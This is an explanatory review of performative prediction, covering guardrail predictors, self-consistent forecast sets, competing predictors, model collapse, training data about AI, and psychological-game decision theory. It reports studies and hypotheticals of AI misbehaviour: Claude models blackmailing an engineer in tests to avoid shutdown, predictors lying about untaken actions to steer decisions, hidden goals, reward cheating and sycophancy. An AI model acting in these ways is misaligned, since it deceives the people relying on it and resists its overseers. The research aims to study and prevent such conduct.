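- R_shell describes predictors before training. If a developer sorted randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by their loss, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band.
- C_bad is the most by which training multiplies that share within a band.

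For illustration, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the result is no stronger than the case for thinking both numbers are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 healthy users might require it to approve 100 harmful messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

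This figure is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation might approve all 10,000 messages. The more detailed version of the bound allows for this, because it weakens if a network can make the harmful errors without much effect on its loss.

The argument for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariance. If no part of training responds to the effects of the answers, training can make dangerous predictors more common only through a feature they happen to share with accurate ones.

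The theorem assumes only that a finite C_bad exists and that training never produces a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. Calling the whole system safe also requires that nobody has slanted the data or the starting probabilities towards a harmful result, and that even a perfect copy of Pₙ would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't establish the second condition, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to serious harm.

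Bengio and colleagues have not shown that R_shell is small for any particular harm, and they say neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claimed value by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a search that found none would not confirm it. Random sampling helps little, because almost no untrained network has a loss as low as a trained one. The exact relation between the ban on using consequences and the formal symmetry is also unresolved. The bound doesn't cover misuse, honest errors caused by missing data, or several predictors that affect one another.

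### Could the predictor acquire goals anyway?

Training doesn't fully determine how a network arrives at its answers. A capable predictor might develop an internal planner with aims of its own, even if nothing in its training rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound classifies predictors by what they do, so it covers a predictor with a hidden goal as well as one that is merely mistaken. To cause harm, the hidden goal would have to make the predictor underestimate danger on many questions. Those errors raise the loss, while training pushes the loss towards zero, which only the honest posterior reaches. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

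The reply is convincing for a predictor with unlimited computing power, since one that matches Pₙ on every question cannot pursue anything else. An actual predictor will always have some error, so the argument again depends on how rare dangerous predictors are. A hidden planner is the kind of single cause that could coordinate 10,000 errors. It might not need a memory to do this, if it reached the same decision each time it met a similar question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in statements, and that their design only partly solves the problem of extracting them.

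### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig tries to remove the choice the scaffold still has to make. The AI reports a set of probabilities, C, and f(C) is the chance of the event after people hear the report. If C contains a single number p, then f(C) is g(p). If C is empty, the AI has declined to answer, and the startup's chance is 0.4.

An obvious requirement is that f(C) be a member of C, but the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it, so the AI would still have to choose. The full range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information. The requirement also doesn't account for how readers may use the answer. An investor who hears "0.1 or 0.9" might settle on 0.9 and act as if the AI had reported only that number.

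Heitzig therefore calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Such a set contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people adopt some part of the report and act on it. The right-hand side defines an operator, F(C), whose fixed points are the strongly self-consistent sets. Enlarging C only adds parts that people could adopt, so F is order-preserving. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others, and the AI reports this set.

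To apply this to the startup, Heitzig has to specify how people react to a set. In the example, they respond to its midpoint m and to its width w, the distance between its lowest and highest members. Ambiguity unsettles them and pulls the result towards 0.4:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The AI can build its answer by starting with the empty set and adding numbers. Declining to answer gives 0.40, so 0.40 belongs in the set. If people adopt 0.40, the chance becomes 0.31, so 0.31 belongs in it too. At the next step, adopting 0.31 alone adds about 0.23, and adopting both numbers adds about 0.27. The process ends with every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because it starts below the repelling fixed point at 0.8.

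Heitzig also defines an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes the no-answer probability and all the fixed points, which are the single-number forecasts that would come true. For the startup, this set runs from 0.10 to 0.90. If the AI has to report an unbroken interval but need not include every fixed point, the smallest answer is 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig proves that, under fairly mild conditions, this smallest interval runs from the no-answer probability to the fixed point that repeated adjustment would reach from there.

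### Whether the set is useful, and who chooses the rule

A forecast of 10% to 90% gives the founder little help in deciding whether to continue, although it warns her that the outcome depends heavily on what people believe. The narrower forecast of 10% to 40% is more informative, but announcing it would hurt her chances more. By Heitzig's formula, it would cut her chance of success from 40% to about 22%, while announcing 10% to 90% would leave it at about 41%. The version with scattered points also leads to 22%, because only the lowest and highest points affect the reaction.

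Heitzig calls the choice between the least set and the even-handed one a real modelling decision, but points out that either rule leaves the AI nothing to choose. The designer chooses the rule instead, and in the founder's case that choice almost doubles or halves her chance. A designer who fixes one rule for all questions can't easily use it to favour a particular company, but also can't foresee whom it will harm.

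A simpler rule could remove the AI's discretion without using sets, such as always starting from the no-answer probability, adjusting repeatedly and announcing the single number reached. The founder would then hear 0.1, and her chance would fall to 10%. The advantage of a set is that it exists even when no single forecast can come true. In the famine example, famine is certain without a forecast, so the set must contain 1. If the government adopts 1, it sends grain and there is no famine, so the set must also contain 0. If it adopts 0, it sends nothing and people starve. The least answer is therefore {0, 1}, which correctly implies that the government's own response will determine whether there is a famine. But if the answer is rounded out to an interval, it becomes 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

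### Predictors in competition

A decision-maker could instead ask what would happen after each available action. If a forecast affects events only by influencing which action people take, it can't change what happens after a given action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist when forecasts are suitably conditioned in this way. They also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to elicit it.

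Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care, which the unit gives to anyone whose predicted risk is above 70%. Under the quadratic rule, the best single forecast is exactly 70%. With that forecast, the patients don't get extra care and the expected penalty is 0.13. Any forecast high enough to get them extra care has an expected penalty of at least 0.41.

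Now suppose the unit asks for a forecast under each kind of care and chooses the one with fewer predicted deaths. An honest predictor reports 90% for ordinary care and 20% for extra care, the patients get extra care, and its expected penalty is 0.16. If it falsely reports 95% for extra care, the unit chooses ordinary care and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The lie goes undiscovered because nobody sees what extra care would have done. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule out this kind of manipulation by a single predictor.

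Hudson solves the problem by using at least two predictors and scoring each one relative to the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors.

Here s is a strictly proper scoring rule, q is the true probability under the chosen action, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the forecasts for that action. The scores always add up to zero. If the predictors disagree about an action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for it. Suppose two predictors, A and B, both report 90% for ordinary care:

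| Forecasts for extra care | Care given | A's penalty | B's penalty | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20%, B: 20% | extra | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| A: 95%, B: 20% | extra | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| A: 95%, B: 95% | ordinary | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

If both predictors lie, the outcome becomes easier to predict for both of them, so neither gains. Either could then gain 0.56 by switching to the truth, so neither has a reason to keep lying. A predictor also loses by exaggerating the benefits of an action. If A said that only 10% would die with ordinary care, the unit would choose ordinary care, 90% would die, and A would score 0.64 below an honest rival.

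In an equilibrium, no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the truth, and that all the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all actions alike, all outcomes alike and all predictors alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can give that guarantee. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

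### Where the competition can fail

The guarantee covers the action that people take. Predictors gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but their forecasts for those actions may still be wrong. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among the ones they are willing to take, so they need not risk a disastrous one.

People also have to describe their options in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast may still influence which dish the diner orders. More detail means more options, but the decision-maker can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other, so finding the best of 1,024 takes ten comparisons.

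A more serious limitation is that the proofs assume all predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose B knows nothing about the patients and always says 50%, and the unit averages the two forecasts, which Hudson's theory allows with two predictors. B's expected penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. If A is honest, the patients get extra care and A's expected penalty is 0.09 lower than B's. If A instead reports 95% for extra care, the averages are 72.5% with extra care and 70% without it. The unit then chooses ordinary care and the gap grows to 0.16, so A again has a reason to steer the decision. A developer can reduce the problem by making two copies of one model compete, since they have the same information.

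Hudson tested this approach in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. The better the forecasts made an action look, the more likely a simulated user was to take it. Hudson trained the predictors on the full gradient, including the effect of a forecast on the user's choice, so they had an incentive to steer that choice.

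Without competition, the predictors became very accurate about the actions they steered the user towards but less accurate about actions overall. The user's results stopped improving early. Hudson made each model compete with an identical copy of itself, or with a slightly different version produced by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Both methods made the forecasts more accurate across all actions, and the user's results kept improving.

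In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as a stop-gradient, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Competition between the dropout versions removed the steering faster and more completely than the stop-gradient, and it left the user better off. The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic rule, averaged the forecasts or added more competitors.

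The simulation shows that competition can remove an incentive to steer that the experimenter deliberately created. Ordinary supervised training already has a stop-gradient, so competition would matter most for a model that searches for high-scoring answers, or one that developers select by its score. Hudson did not test a model capable of either strategy against real people.

### What each design needs

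All three designs rely on forecasts about things that never happen. Bengio and colleagues need the predictor to know the effect of announcements nobody has made. They suggest creating small situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Heitzig needs to know how people would react to every part of a set, but only the set the AI reports produces an outcome to learn from. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the rest. In Hudson's design, a predictor is penalised for a false forecast about an untaken action only if a rival can gain by getting people to take that action.

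The practical drawbacks differ more. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees depend on training with labelled data from the start, so a developer couldn't begin with an existing language model or pick the version that performed best in real use. Heitzig's design may give answers too wide to act on. Competition requires a second set of forecasts and somebody who can list the available actions. A hospital can meet these requirements, but a newspaper can't when its forecast reaches thousands of bank depositors.

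The evidence for all of these proposals is thin. Hudson trained models, but only in the small simulation. Heitzig gives proofs and a calculated example with an invented reaction. Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem, but nobody has measured its two main quantities, and they leave empirical tests to later work.

Heitzig suggests using the least fixed point as the scaffold's rule for choosing among answers, which would combine two of the designs. The scaffold currently releases a single number, so developers would have to change it to release a set. Hudson's competition is harder to add, because it scores predictors on what happens after people act on their forecasts, and consequence-invariant training excludes that information.

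## Language models trained on text about AI and on their own output

Bengio and colleagues' predictor would treat what people write as evidence about the writers, whereas ordinary language models learn to continue a text as its author probably would. To turn one into a chatbot, a developer gives it a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and has it write the assistant's next reply. The model is then predicting the behaviour of a character whose words it also writes. If it predicts that the assistant will be cautious, it writes cautious replies, which make the prediction correct.

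The reaction map here takes the character that the model predicts and returns the character that users see. In this simple picture, every character is a fixed point, like the announcements in the world where Oesterheld and colleagues began their proof. A friendly assistant and a hostile one are equally self-consistent, so the loop doesn't correct a drift from one to the other. Something else has to determine which character appears, and the text about AI in the model's training data may be part of it.

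### A character with few instructions

In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers left the assistant badly underspecified. They asked for a helpful, honest and harmless character, which leaves most of its personality open, and the training text contained no such assistants to copy. Once people had written about real chatbots, later models could fill the gaps from those accounts. In comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that developers make the problem worse by teaching the assistant to describe itself as a text predictor. That description doesn't help the model work out the next reply, because a text predictor's reply is whatever it predicts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out a related view, the persona selection model, in which the traits of a simulated assistant largely determine how a chatbot behaves.

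Novels, news stories and safety research often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), warned that a model trained on such text may behave the same way when it has to play an AI. Warnings about misaligned AI would then help to produce it. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

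The loop can also run from one generation of models to the next. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, a writer called janus imagines models that have read about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and start to imitate it. If developers penalise every mention of Sydney, the next model may learn to hide what it knows. People then notice and write about this, and later models read that all chatbots are secretly like Sydney. janus would rather train a model to acknowledge Sydney's influence and explain how it differs from Sydney.

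### The case that later training matters more

After a model learns to predict text, developers begin post-training, in which they train it on sample conversations and reward good replies. Evan Hubinger, replying to the same essay, expects post-training to outweigh anything the model has read about AI. He imagines a model with only a good persona and a bad one, and guesses that more discussion of misalignment might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits. A two-bit shift toward the bad persona would multiply its odds by four. If post-training then moved the odds 20 bits the other way, a factor of about a million, what the model had read would hardly matter.

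AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes a similar case. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI tries to make its successor loyal to itself. Critics objected that such stories might come true because AIs read them. The article cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on invented documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat. The model cheated more on a difficult task, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

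These replies are strongest for situations that post-training covers. One reader of the AI Futures post suggested that in other situations a model falls back on characters from its training data. Sam Marks, another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay, pointed out that post-training can also go wrong by rewarding bad conduct that nobody notices, and doubted that better stories would help much in that case.

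### Changing what a model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

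The researchers then asked 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the AI designs its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. For 2,671 of the questions, they had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, but they had generated none for the other 1,503.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
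|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Examples of well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions that no document had covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them only brought the model to 50%, the score expected from random choice, on one set of questions and made no difference on the other. Filtering helped, but the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining text, including passages about sinister non-human characters, so its effect may not come only from removing discussion of misaligned AI.

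All four models then went through the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read only ordinary text, so the good examples still had an effect. The effect of the bad examples didn't last, and the model that had read them ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

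Developers may not need to train a new model from the beginning. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the initial training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. But each test was a single choice between two options, the researchers trained each model only once, and the post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

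### Writing the character in advance

Anthropic uses the loop deliberately. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*), which describes in about 20,000 words the values and character that Claude should have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how Anthropic uses the constitution in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Askell leads the company's work on Claude's personality.

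*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with documents about the constitution. The researchers wanted to know why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Those models' safety post-training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without software tools, but in the test the model used tools and acted on its own. The researchers concluded that the model drew on its pretraining text instead and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

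To change what the model would fall back on, the researchers used a language model to write documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that lived up to it. They trained a model on these as ordinary text, then on general conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than chats with the same information. The researchers suggest this is because a model learns facts mainly from documents, whereas chats may only teach it that the assistant tends to make such claims.

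Training on examples of good conduct worked much better when the examples included reasons. About 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best set of transcripts resembling the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

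The improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This was a fairly gentle test of persistence, because the researchers chose tasks that rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A document about Claude can shape the assistant only as far as the model plays the assistant as Claude.

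### When the examples disagree with the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models that choose ships for trading voyages. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had been trained on the profit documents.

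The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that showed the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time, even though the documents had contained 190 million tokens. In ordinary conversation, the charter model could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

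The documents therefore determined which character the model adopted when the examples fitted two, but a few examples that fitted only one could override the documents' effect. This supports Hubinger's view that post-training dominates. It is consistent with Anthropic's results, where the later training agreed with the documents, but it implies that those results depended on that agreement.

Reading about the charter helped even when the examples were consistent but demonstrated only five of the seven rules. It raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. In another model, reading about the charter made a difference of 34 percentage points after supervised training but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones the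 study copied.

### When a model's output becomes its training data

Models also train on text that earlier models wrote, whether or not it is about AI. This is a form of retraining in which the deployed model produces some or all of the next dataset. Suppose that a phrase appears in 10% of human documents, and that each new model trains on 10,000 documents and reproduces the frequencies in them. If the previous model wrote all of these documents, the new model will on average use the phrase as often as the previous one did. Sampling adds an error of about 0.3 percentage points each round, and nothing corrects it, so the frequency drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays.

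Rare material disappears first. A phrase found in one document in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of 10,000 documents, and after that no later model can recover it. Researchers call this deterioration model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures (2026)* says it is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and typically becomes visible within a few generations when developers add too little new human data.

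If people write a share α of each round's documents, the slope of the reaction map falls from 1 to 1 − α, and the true frequency becomes an attracting fixed point. The size of α still matters a great deal. The last column below is for models that also overuse the phrase by 0.1 percentage points compared with their training data. The loop multiplies this bias by 1/α.

| Share of human documents | Typical random error | Lasting error from the bias |
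|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 points | 0.11 points |
| 10% | 0.7 points | 1 point |
| 1% | 2.1 points | 10 points |
| 0% | grows every round | grows every round |

This may explain why recent papers appear to disagree. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% of real data makes a qualitative difference, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares are insufficient and that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. In the example, 1% is enough to stop the phrase's frequency from wandering endlessly, but a tiny bias still doubles it. A high share of real data limits such errors much more. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that when 90% of each round's data was fresh, the model's output distribution remained stable throughout.

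Developers can also keep all the old data and add each model's output to it. The share of human data then shrinks towards zero, but each new batch counts for less, as it did for the farmers who averaged all past prices. With equal batches, the random error in the example never exceeds about 0.4 points. The bias still accumulates, but takes 1,000 rounds to reach about 0.75 points. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, and that stability also depends on how good the first model is and how the sample size changes. The paper itself studies whether labels generated by earlier models can cause an automatic selection step to discard variables that matter.

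### Whether a trait grows

Training on its own writing could also make a model's personality more extreme, but Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that in most runs the trait they tested held steady or faded. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, they gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, misanthropy or a tendency to give harmful advice, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, so the title describes something close to a fixed point. Of 270 runs that used free-form documents, only 12 showed a clear increase in the trait, which the researchers defined as at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

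The increases were fragile. In one experiment with chat replies, superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but almost vanished when it was trained on 26. Models with stronger traits usually wrote worse, and one very optimistic model produced little except lucky emojis.

In these runs, every new model started from the same original. When Roe and colleagues instead let each model continue from its predecessor and trained it to prefer the predecessor's replies to the original model's, traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this. The preference was artificial and stood in for users who always like the newest model best.

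Training a model on its own answers can also weaken one fault while strengthening another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to answer related questions in similar ways, using labels drawn from its own output. In 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave, the methods generally reduced cheating for reward and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Africa and Mani attribute the difference mainly to how the labelling process shifts the training data, and less to the rule each method uses to select answers.

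## Agents whose payoff depends on what they expect themselves to do

An agent's expectation about its own choice can change which choice is best. Suppose an agent must choose L or R and expects to choose L with probability q. Its payoff is q if it chooses L and 1 − q if it chooses R, so L is better when q is above ½ and R is better when q is below ½. The agent can therefore be certain of choosing either one and be right. If q = ½, both choices have a payoff of ½, so the agent has no reason to prefer one and can toss a fair coin, which matches its expectation. The values of q consistent with the agent choosing what is best for it are 0, ½ and 1.

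If the payments are swapped, so that L earns 1 − q and R earns q, the agent gains by surprising itself. The more strongly it expects L, the more R earns, and the only consistent value of q is ½.

The reaction map here takes the expected probability of L and returns the best probability with which to choose it. Like the famine map, it jumps at ½. Unlike the famine map, it has a fixed point, because the agent is indifferent at the jump and may choose L with any probability, which fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line. Brouwer's theorem covers only maps with one output for each input. Kakutani's theorem extends it to maps that return a set of permitted outputs, provided that each set is non-empty and convex and that the graph includes its own edges. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

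### Games with beliefs in the payoffs

In ordinary game theory, payoffs depend on what the players do. In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) let payoffs depend on beliefs as well, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. Economists have since used these psychological games to study emotions, reciprocity and concern for one's image.

Let σ be a set of strategies, one for each player, and let χᵢ(σ) be player i's beliefs when everyone believes that the players are following σ, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Then σ is a psychological Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

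vᵢ(χᵢ(σ), σ) ≥ vᵢ(χᵢ(σ), σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ),

where vᵢ is the player's payoff and σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The beliefs are the same on both sides, so a player who considers switching takes everyone's expectations as given. Geanakoplos and colleagues proved that a finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise and payoffs are continuous in both beliefs and strategies.

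One of their examples is the bravery game, which Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2020) restate in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*. A man can be bold or timid, and q is the probability he thinks his friends assign to his being bold. He gets 2 − q if he is bold and 3(1 − q) if he is timid, so he should be bold only if q is at least ½. The equilibria are again at q = 0, ½ and 1. He gets 3 if everyone expects him to be timid and he is, but only 1 if everyone expects him to be bold and he is. His friends get 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so they would prefer the equilibrium in which he is bold.

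### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, applies the same idea to one person at two times. The person first forms an expectation, which she cannot later undo, and then chooses. In a personal equilibrium, her plan is the best one available given her expectation, and carrying it out produces exactly what she expected. If payoffs are continuous and she can randomise among her options, a personal equilibrium always exists.

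In Kőszegi's simplest example, an agent chooses between z and z′. If she expected to choose z, she gets a payoff of 3 from z and 2 from z′. If she expected to choose z′, she gets 0 from z and 1 from z′. Either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling, but she is better off expecting and choosing z. A pessimist may be in the worse equilibrium if her low expectations leave her without the energy to study or exercise.

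Kőszegi also describes a shopper who compares what she gets with what she expected and minds a loss more than she enjoys an equal gain. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth £60 to her and costs £75. Her payoff is the value of what she ends up with, plus any gain over her expectations, minus twice any loss.

| | Buys | Doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to buy | −15 | −45 |
| Expected not to buy | −105 | 0 |

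A shopper is looking at a £75 pair of shoes that are worth £60 to her. If she expected to buy them, going without them feels like a loss, so she pays £15 more than they are worth to her. If she didn't expect to buy them, spending £75 feels like a loss, so she keeps her money. Both expectations are self-fulfilling at any price between £40 and £90.

Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people choose their preferred personal equilibrium, the one with the highest expected payoff among the plans they would carry out. The shopper would then buy the shoes only if they cost less than £60. This rule settles the choice if people can pick an expectation and believe it. Kőszegi doubts that a pessimist can always do this, and notes that giving up an existing expectation may be painful.

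The rule also can't help if the only equilibrium is a poor one. Kőszegi imagines a diner who would get a payoff of 2 from expecting a light meal and eating it, and 1 from expecting a rich meal and eating it. But if she expects the light meal, she would get 3 by eating the rich one instead. She knows she would do this, so she can't expect the light meal, and she ends up with 1. If she could order the light meal in advance, she would get 2. A developer is in a similar position when retraining settles on a stable model that isn't optimal.

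An option that nobody takes can also change the equilibrium. Kőszegi's athlete, recovering from knee surgery, can train hard, train half-heartedly or not train. If she expects to train hard, she is tempted to train half-heartedly, and if she expects to train half-heartedly, she loses the motivation to train at all. Leaving randomisation aside, her only self-fulfilling expectation is not to train, which earns 4. If the half-hearted option is replaced with a motivating personal trainer, expecting not to train is no longer self-fulfilling, because she would then hire the trainer. Her only self-fulfilling expectation is now to train hard by herself, which earns 16, and she never hires the trainer.

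### When no expectation is consistent

*Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl et al., 2013) gives the example of Bob, who wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. If Alice assigns probability α to the proposal, Bob's payoff could be 1 − α for proposing and α for waiting. This is the same problem the self-surprising agent faces, and its equilibrium is α = ½.

But Alice's surprise may not come in degrees. Suppose Bob gets 1 if he proposes when she isn't certain he will, or if he waits when she is certain he will propose, and 0 otherwise. If his plan leaves any chance of waiting, Alice isn't certain, so he should propose for sure. If he plans to propose for sure, she is certain, so he should wait. No plan is consistent, even if Bob can randomise. The 1989 theorem doesn't apply because his payoff jumps when α reaches 1. Bob is never indifferent between proposing and waiting, so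 the gap in the graph remains.

The result requires Alice to know Bob's plan, including any probabilities in it, and Bob to know that she does. In the 2020 paper, Bjorndahl and colleagues formalize this by making each player certain of the other's type, which determines the other's plan. They also give an example with two types of player, in which the observer always mistakes one type for the other. This example has an equilibrium, in which the two types choose different acts and both surprise the observer.

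Bob loses very little here by missing an equilibrium. If he plans to propose with probability 99.9%, he expects to earn 0.999, and no other choice could earn him more than 1. In the famine case, by contrast, every forecast was wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

### Death in Damascus

An agent's prediction of its own act can also matter because someone else has made the same prediction. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) retells the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there because the appointment was for Aleppo. Suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book compiled from very reliable predictions of where he would be. He will die if the book names the city he chooses and live otherwise.

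Gibbard and Harper's paper introduced causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected effects. The man's journey can't change what is already in the book. But if he expects to go to Aleppo with probability q, he should assign a probability of about q to the book listing Aleppo. His chance of survival then seems to be 1 − q in Aleppo and q in Damascus, so, as with the self-surprising agent, whichever city he leans towards looks more dangerous.

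Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a man who starts with a 0.01% chance of travelling to Aleppo. After Death's warning, he could decide quickly by ignoring what his choice reveals about Death's appointment book, which names the city where he will die. He then gives Aleppo a 0.01% chance of being the fatal city and flees there. Once he has decided to go, however, that figure is badly wrong. Evidential decision theory treats each act as evidence of what the book says, so both cities look fatal and it recommends the more comfortable one.

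The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable act, one that still looks best to someone who knows they will do it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a formal definition. Act A is ratifiable if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B,

where U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of B for someone who has learned that they will do A. Ratifiable acts are fixed points of the map from the act an agent expects to the act that is then best. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus.

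A ratifiable act can still lead to a poor result. Jeffrey had in mind Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice, because it earns $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done. But people who take both usually find the closed box empty. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (Geanakoplos, 1996) describes the option of taking both as an extra choice that makes a person worse off by changing what others expect.

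### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each act and works out how much each act is worth given those probabilities. It then shifts probability towards the acts that look better than its present state of indecision, and repeats the process.

In one of Skyrms's examples, a Nice Demon predicts which of two acts you will choose. If the prediction is right, you get 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2. Both acts are ratifiable. If you start with a 90% chance of choosing Act 1, it looks worth 0.9 and Act 2 only 0.2, so you become surer of Act 1 and end up with 1. If you had started with a chance of Act 1 below two thirds, you would have ended up choosing Act 2 and getting 2. As with the startup's forecasts, the starting point determines which attracting fixed point you reach.

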